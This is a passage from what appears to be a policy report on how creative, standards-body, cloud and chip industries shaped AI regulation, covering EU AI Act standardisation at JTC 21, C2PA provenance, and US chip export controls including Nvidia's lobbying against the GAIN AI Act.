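In Brazil, musicians, authors and publishers asked for control over training data and payment for its use. The Senate gave them most of this when it passed an AI bill, Bill 2338, on 10 December 2024. Developers would have to disclose the protected works they used, owners could refuse to allow that use, and commercial developers would have to pay. The same bill places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it defines largely by their effects on fundamental rights. The copyright chapter did not change those duties, but both depended on the same vote in the lower house. That vote had not taken place by the end of 2025, and copyright was one of the main disputes. Brazil's bill therefore combined copyright with AI regulation, as Peter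 Kyle chose to do in Britain, although in Brazil the creative industries had campaigned to be included.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. It is one of the few laws outside Europe and the United States with something like a frontier duty. Technology companies and start-up groups asked for more time, and the government responded with a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). The safety duty stayed in the law. A separate telecom position is hard to identify because SK Telecom, the largest mobile operator, also trains large models under a government programme, and when it asks for lighter rules on model-making, it does so as a developer rather than as an incumbent.

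Australia's creative industries won the clearest victory. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of a copyright exception for AI training. Publishers, music companies and authors campaigned against it, and in October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. The government then asked an advisory group of copyright owners and technology companies to look at licensing instead.

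The same Commission report also recommended pausing work on mandatory safety rules for high-risk AI, which the government had proposed in 2024 and which would have covered general-purpose models. The government largely followed this advice in December 2025, when it announced that it would rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. It had rejected the Commission's suggestion on copyright after a well-organised industry objected, but no comparable industry opposed the pause on safety rules. Olson's theory predicts this pattern. There is no sign that the copyright campaign caused the government to drop the safety rules, and the Commission had separate reasons for recommending the pause, mainly that regulation could lower productivity.

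## Standards committees

On a standards committee, a company's employees can write part of the text, whereas a submission to a consultation has to persuade an official. The EU relies on these committees for much of the AI Act's detail, especially for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The Act requires providers of these systems to manage risks and reach a suitable level of accuracy, but leaves the methods to harmonised standards.

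Providers can ignore the standards and interpret the law for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and legally safer. For this reason, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that the Act's real rule-making would take place in standardisation.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Two private organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which now has five working groups.

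The European Commission sent its first standardisation request in May 2023. A new version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten topics: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). Each standard then goes through the stages below.

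| Stage | Who decides | What a company's expert can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Very little |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Supply the first text, edit the draft, argue for changes |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, which also collect comments from non-members | Help write the national position |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Help decide how the country votes |
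| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Nothing official |

A standard gains legal effect in the final stage, when the Commission checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's register of laws. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert reported that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

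A company probably has its best chance to shape a standard when drafting starts. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting text. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change to comply.

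Large companies have an advantage in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and not for a country. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, and so send several people. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager."

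Each country has a mirror committee that follows JTC 21 and agrees the country's position for votes. Companies or consultancies supplied 56% of the members of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position but has some freedom in how to do so. One expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

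Small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have an EU-funded organisation with the right to take part but not to vote.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identities or employers. So Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, built its own list. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through profiles for talks and conferences.

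This produced 143 names. Companies employed 54 of these people and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 fell outside these groups.

The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that it couldn't confirm every membership, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to list themselves than others. That seems optimistic, since a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant has much less to gain.

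JTC 21's survey, begun in March 2025, appears to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% figure for the company share. The European Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority. The survey may have counted consultants as independents. Counting them that way in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would lower the company share to 38%, so both results could be right. Outsiders can't check because the survey results are behind a login.

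The 55% is also a poor measure of Big Tech's presence, because more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. These seven, all from hybrid firms, make up about 5% of the sample. IBM and Huawei had four each, and Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also sent people. Most European companies, including those in telecom, had only one representative. The account mentions no insurer or media company, and insiders described every industry lobby other than Big Tech as negligible. Of the five incumbent industries, only cloud and chips are visibly present, and cloud is represented largely by hybrid firms.

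Attendance is a weak guide to influence. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that employs one of the five could have more influence than one with ten silent members. But Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Measuring influence would require the successive drafts, the comments on them and the names of the commenters' employers, and most of this is confidential.

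For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about drafting and negotiation. Those from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. This fits what Corporate Europe Observatory heard from more than ten people active in the field. Some people may have been interviewed for both, so the two sources aren't necessarily independent.

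AI standards tend to be vague. Corporate Europe Observatory blames large companies that want rules they can easily satisfy. Gornet also finds large companies over-represented and influential, but adds that standards bodies keep standards general to avoid hard moral choices, such as how much bias is acceptable. Technical experts found the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confusing. If avoiding moral choices is the main cause, a more balanced committee might write standards that are just as vague.

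### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's position seemed difficult to reconcile with EU case law. The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must subject the work on them to "detailed monitoring".

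In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty. It said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed every draft in February 2025. But it rejected most of what the complaint asked for:

- It held no record of the experts' employers.
- Drafts and minutes are not EU law, so the ruling that gives the public access to finished standards doesn't cover them.
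- Publishing drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would shut out AI providers, whose expertise JTC 21 needs.

The last point is a reasonable argument against banning companies from the committee, but it doesn't apply to publishing who employs its members.

CEN and CENELEC sent their own answer, which the Commission attached. They cited their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work, and pointed out that anyone can comment at the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform outsiders, such as running a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

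Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She also suggested ways to make the process more transparent, though the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow them.

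The decision doesn't settle whether companies have captured any AI standard, because the inquiry examined the Commission's supervision, not who changed a particular text.

### A shortcut for late drafts

The standards were originally due in April 2025, according to slides from the Council of the EU. Most were still unfinished that autumn. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version of the standard.

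One objection to postponing comments is that it favours people who were already active. If Gornet's interviews are representative, these people are more likely to have an employer paying for their time. Another is that it weakens the public enquiry, the only stage open to everyone. A consumer group might point out a serious gap and see it fixed only in the second edition, after companies had built their compliance systems around the first.

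CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The Commission also supported the measures, and its representatives told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The lack of finished standards became a reason for postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems.

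The shortcut didn't end the delays. JTC 21 had expected to send a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went to enquiry on 28 May and by then covered only logging. The cybersecurity draft went on 7 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. National bodies still held a formal vote on EN 18286, the first standard to take legal effect, so they kept their second say on it.

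### A standard that came from outside Europe

JTC 21 can adopt texts from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, instead of writing every standard itself. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, has worked on AI since 2018. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones.

Chip and telecom companies hold higher positions on SC 42 than any identified on JTC 21. In early 2025 the chair of SC 42 was a vice-president of Futurewei, the research arm of Huawei, which makes telecom equipment and chips. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of the committee's working groups. The leader of a working group decides when it has reached consensus, which can matter more than a vote.

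The best-documented case of corporate influence involves ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and then became JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European work. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the United States and Big Tech pushed hard to use 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement.

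Opponents argued that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the EU AI Act because it deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could follow it and weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The Commission agreed that the standard didn't meet the Act's requirements. The European standards committee JTC 21 then went through it line by line, kept what fitted and replaced the rest to produce EN 18286.

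The companies that wanted 42001 used unchanged therefore lost, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that Big Tech was deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. Companies can also have a lot of influence before a European draft exists, since JTC 21 started from a text that a Microsoft employee had edited elsewhere.

A rule about managing AI quality affects Microsoft mainly as an AI developer, so this example is limited evidence about the cloud industry. No similar record exists of a telecom operator or chip maker changing a text at JTC 21.

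### Telecom companies' longer experience

Telecom and chip companies have negotiated standards for decades because phones from different manufacturers have to work on the same networks. They also have a financial reason to take part, because a company whose patented method becomes part of a mobile standard can charge other manufacturers to use it. Qualcomm has built a large licensing business this way.

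Much of that work happens at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which companies join directly rather than through a national delegation. The Commission nevertheless left ETSI out of its AI Act request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In the 2025 request, the Commission only tells CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate.

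BT, Telefónica and Huawei were among the founders of the group on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecom standards body, in 2019, along with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2025 the group's successor published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, covering threats such as tampering with training data. These requirements are relevant to frontier models, since a stolen or sabotaged model could cause severe harm. However, they grew out of a code of practice that the British government wrote, so the telecom companies' membership isn't evidence that those companies determined the contents.

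Governments have the final say at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, but companies can join and propose standards. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ITU standards often become policy in developing countries that lack the resources to write their own, so a vendor that shapes one may influence rules in those countries without lobbying their governments. These proposals concerned surveillance and did not address dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

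### Media companies and proof of origin

Media companies have put more effort into content provenance, which means recording where a photo, video or sound file came from and how people have changed it. In 2021 the BBC founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) with Adobe, Microsoft, Truepic and the chip companies Arm and Intel. The coalition combined two earlier projects, in which the *New York Times* and Canada's public broadcaster had also taken part. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI later joined its steering committee.

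The coalition's standard works by attaching a signed record to a file:

1. A camera, editing program or AI model writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a digital certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash to see whether the file still matches.

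A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. Anyone can remove the record, so its absence doesn't prove that a file is fake.

News organisations benefit because they can prove that a clip is theirs. Early versions of the standard also let creators state that they didn't want AI developers to train on a file, which served the industry's copyright interests. As in Yandle's theory, a measure against deception can attract companies that have a commercial use for it.

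The EU now requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the technical details fall outside the standards request JTC 21 is working on. The Commission began work on a separate voluntary code for them in November 2025. Marking could limit some large-scale deception, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping somebody make a weapon or from escaping its developer's control.

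### Frontier models and the missing request

JTC 21's ten topics all concern high-risk systems. The request covers the AI Act's requirements for those systems, not its separate articles on general-purpose models with systemic risk. EN 18286 is also aimed mainly at organisations that supply high-risk systems, and the dispute over its contents did not change the EU's duties for frontier models.

Standards for high-risk AI systems have some relevance to frontier AI. A frontier developer that sells its own recruitment tool could have to follow the high-risk rules for that product. Methods for testing robustness or protecting a model from attack may also be useful for frontier models. But a standard that judges a system by its intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, is poorly suited to a general model whose most dangerous uses are unintended.

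Providers of systemic-risk models can rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard for those models exists. If the Commission requests one from JTC 21, the committee's membership will matter directly for catastrophic risk. The committee has some relevant expertise, as people from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing risks from advanced AI, attended its November 2025 meeting as members of national delegations.

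Most of the drafting specific to frontier safety has happened outside the standards committees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as safety frameworks and how to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. All six members build frontier models, so Microsoft, Google and Amazon participate as developers rather than as cloud companies. No telecom operators, insurers or publishers are members.

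Incumbents have had more access to the work of NIST, the American standards agency. In 2024 NIST drafted voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, including for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same year, it set up the government's AI safety consortium to support such work. The consortium's more than 200 founding members included Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm as well as the main frontier developers. The membership list doesn't show how the chip companies used their access.

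International standards may also affect frontier developers' duties through the standards clauses in California's and New York's laws. ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious candidate to cite, and Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. But the Commission's objection to 42001 would apply here too, because the state laws are about harm to the public, while 42001 lets a company define risk mainly as risk to itself. A developer could therefore follow 42001 fully and still disclose very little about the dangers these laws were meant to reduce.

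## Chips and cloud: the fight over computing power

Computing power is physical, so a government can count it and limit who buys it, whereas a regulator has to take much of a developer's safety framework on trust. This gives chip makers and cloud providers more direct influence over frontier AI than any other incumbent industry has. Their lobbying is still hard to judge, because Washington has written most of its rules on computing power with China in mind.

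### Why computing power matters to safety

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the usual case for regulating AI through chips. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Chips can also be counted, sellers can refuse a buyer, and very few companies can make the best ones. A government can therefore use chips to find out who is training large models, influence who is able to, and enforce rules on those who do.

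Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, would take roughly 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips running for 90 days, an order that a seller would be unlikely to miss. This estimate assumes that an H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second in training and that a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that, so the run would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 were as fast as an H200, they would be enough for about 27 such runs at once.

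Regulating AI by computing power becomes less effective over time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models it was meant to cover.

A more basic problem is that export controls place no safety duty on American developers. If American companies build the first models that could cause a catastrophe, limits on sales to China won't have stopped them. The limits might make things worse by leaving more chips for those companies and encouraging the view that the United States is in a race and must not slow down.

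Supporters reply that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful, keeps the most capable systems away from a rival's military, and gives Washington something to trade in a future agreement on AI. The first benefit depends on developers using that time to be careful, which export law doesn't require.

The politicians who want tighter chip controls mostly talk about rivalry. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened with a statement about national security and a race to "control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, did call for reining in AI development, but described that as a fight for the next Congress. She argued for chip controls on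 the grounds that people who disagree about regulating AI can still agree on keeping it from the Chinese military.

So a defeat for Nvidia on exports isn't automatically a gain for frontier safety, and a victory isn't automatically a loss.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could expect to be refused. Most other countries were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips until 2027, though companies that accepted security conditions could buy more.

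The rule also limited where American cloud providers could build. A provider with the most favourable status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the capped group.

Two parts of the rule came close to being frontier AI regulation. One required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The other required approved data centres to follow security standards, partly to prevent the theft of weights. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk include a similar duty to protect weights.

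Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, attacked it before its release, arguing that it would shrink the market for American companies and give the lost business to Chinese ones. Oracle had recently announced a $6.5 billion cloud investment in Malaysia, one of the countries subject to the rule's caps. Microsoft, by contrast, first said that it could comply, and in February 2025 it asked the new administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards.

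This fits the earlier prediction that cloud providers oppose limits on their own data centres abroad. Microsoft's position also matters for the duty test, because it would have kept the part of the rule most relevant to catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That decision dropped the security standards and the control on weights along with the caps. Oracle and Nvidia got what they wanted, but the administration had its own reasons. Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing AI deals with governments that the caps would have restricted.

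### First refusal for American buyers

Congress's next attempt, the GAIN AI Act, split the industry. It would have required companies such as Nvidia and AMD to offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, wanted it in the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts measures that might not pass alone.

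The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the act and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff it did too. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and would benefit from being first in line when chips are scarce.

One of the riskier predictions was that cloud providers would oppose their chip suppliers on exports, and on this bill they did. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because Microsoft and Amazon also train frontier models and may have wanted the chips for that rather than to rent out. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, so it has little reason to protect Nvidia's sales.

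Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would therefore restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. According to TipRanks, a financial news site, the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia was also portraying the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". This was an odd charge, because the bill imposed no safety duties and would probably have sped up frontier training in the United States by giving American developers priority access to chips.

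The White House agreed with Nvidia and lobbied against the act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had repeatedly argued that selling more American chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership. Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican senators on 3 December 2025, as Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that legislators had kept the act out of the defence bill.

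Those meetings are poor evidence of cause, since the decision may already have been made. It matters more whether the act would have failed without Nvidia's opposition. A White House that wanted to sell more chips to China had its own reason to oppose the act, and nobody outside the negotiations can easily separate the two influences.

The hardware site 3DTested pointed out that China's own restrictions on importing Nvidia products greatly reduced the value of Nvidia's victory.

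### The H200 decision

The government changed its treatment of particular chips several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls, or AMD's comparable MI308. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and AMD expected to lose up to $800 million. The administration reversed its decision in July, and the companies were to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Legis1 described that bargain as controversial with both parties in Congress.

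The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. On 8 December 2025, five days after the meetings in Washington, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. In January 2026, a Commerce rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce supply to American customers. The GAIN AI Act had a similar aim, but under the Commerce rule officials applied the test and American customers got no right of first refusal.

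Commerce was not very selective about the buyers. It approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

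### Three bills in one defence package

In July 2026 legislators moved to put three export measures into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as they stood on 4 December:

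- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips of the Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also addresses remote use of chips in overseas data centres by Chinese AI companies.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
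- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules.

By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The companies had some outside support. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, by former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), asked for a "clean" bill that would not harm the chip industry.

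Their task became harder on 29 October, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips into China.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described Commerce's interim rule of 16 November as the first policy response to the scandal. Six days earlier, a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), predicted that the allegations would help the three bills.

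Scott first announced his support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal. The final text had not been released by 5 December. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it, so the companies could still get the wording changed.

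The scandal probably made the bills harder to remove from the package, but it wasn't why they were there, since legislators had moved to add them three months before it broke. Nvidia had the White House's support and an undamaged reputation when it helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. A year later, a senator who removed chip controls at Nvidia's request would have had to defend that decision during an investigation.

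Opponents of the controls won a concession before Scott's endorsement. The MATCH Act would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the negotiated version requires them to get American permission instead. The equipment makers had a strong interest in this change. ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. But negotiators might also have softened the wording to secure cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments.

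At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reported that Huang did not recall the comment. One of the earlier predictions would be wrong if a chip maker asked for tighter limits on its own sales, but a remark that a hostile senator attributes to Huang, and that Huang doesn't remember, is not enough to show that this happened.

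### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia has lost sales in China, which supplied $17 billion of its revenue, about 13% of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The company now tells investors to expect nothing from China, according to Faisal, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reports Nvidia's broader argument that the controls, which are meant to keep AI from foreign militaries, could make the United States lose its dominance of the AI market. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and write their software for Huawei's chips. Huawei can use the revenue to improve and may eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries, at which point the United States would have lost both the sales and its ability to withhold the chips.

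The speed of this process matters most. Huawei depends on factories that can't buy the best chip-making machines, and Chinese companies still go to considerable trouble to get Nvidia's products. Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Smuggling would make little sense if buyers had an equally good substitute at home.

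But China has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, which suggests that Beijing wants its own chip industry to grow whatever Washington decides. This weakens both the claim that more sales would keep China dependent on American chips and the case for the controls, because China may become self-sufficient with or without them. The controls are most useful if they delay China in the years when frontier AI first becomes dangerous, and nobody knows when those years are.

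Nvidia objects to location checks partly on technical grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a tracking device or a "kill switch" into a chip would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. The checks also posed a commercial risk. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained a back door, and customers in other countries might ask the same question.

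That objection applies more to remote shutdown than to checking where a chip is. One proposed method works as follows:

1. Each chip holds a secret key that only it can use to sign messages.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance.

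Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. If it responds to a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. The method doesn't require a way to turn the chip off, but it fails if somebody extracts the key. If a chip stops responding, officials learn only that they should look for it.

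Nvidia has since moved some way towards its critics. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the changes on 30 November, three days before the hearing. One change requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia can consistently accept software that customers install while opposing a mandatory hardware feature, and the Chip Security Act may leave room for that position because it includes inventory monitoring as an option. Still, the programme makes it harder to argue that customers find tracking itself unacceptable.

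Huang also planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to anyone who diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Even if this is true, it supports a location check, which is meant to show sellers where their chips go.

### The $10.5 million campaign

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) gives the most detailed account of how Nvidia fought the controls. It reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. As a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, Teter also helped direct its lobbying.

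The association itself spent far less than the $10.5 million. Turner (2026), retelling the CBS story in *Brian Mast*, puts the association's 2025 lobbying spending at $1.8 million, its highest ever, and Nvidia's at nearly $5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found $4.97 million in Nvidia's own reports but could not trace another $3.7 million of CBS's total.

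The three amounts add up to about $10.5 million, but the untraced part might be spending from another year, or fees to outside firms that Nvidia had already included in its own figure. The traceable $6.8 million is only an upper limit for chip exports, because the filings cover every subject the two organisations lobbied on. The $5 million that Banks claimed at the hearing Nvidia had spent against the GAIN AI Act is likewise an upper limit, since it was roughly Nvidia's whole lobbying budget for 2025.

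The accounts of Teter's access are more revealing than the money. Three people with knowledge of Teter's communications told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A former official of the association said Teter had co-opted it to lobby against stricter controls. These claims are serious, but the sources are unnamed, and some may have lost arguments with Teter.

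Nvidia's policy on public engagement states that a seat on a trade association's board doesn't mean the company agrees with the association's positions. This is a normal disclaimer and doesn't show whether Nvidia influenced those positions. The association's request that government buyers use several AI vendors is some evidence that Nvidia didn't fully control it. On export controls, however, the other members' interests were similar to Nvidia's, so Teter may not have needed to co-opt anyone.

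### Was the H200 decision regulatory capture?

The approval of H200 sales is the best candidate for regulatory capture among these decisions, because policy changed in the industry's favour and there is a lot of evidence about who wanted the change. One account of the public interest for Carpenter and Moss's test is that Commerce should not license advanced chips to companies that supply China's military. The administration accepted something like this when it limited sales to approved customers.

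By that account, policy shifted away from the public interest. Commerce went from refusing nearly all such sales to approving some to firms with military ties. The Pentagon's listing of Tencent and Alibaba supports this reading, though it would be weaker evidence of a bad decision if it came after the approval. Sacks's view is the main objection. If American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, the sales could serve the public even when some buyers are objectionable. No approved chips had shipped by May, so this theory remains untested.

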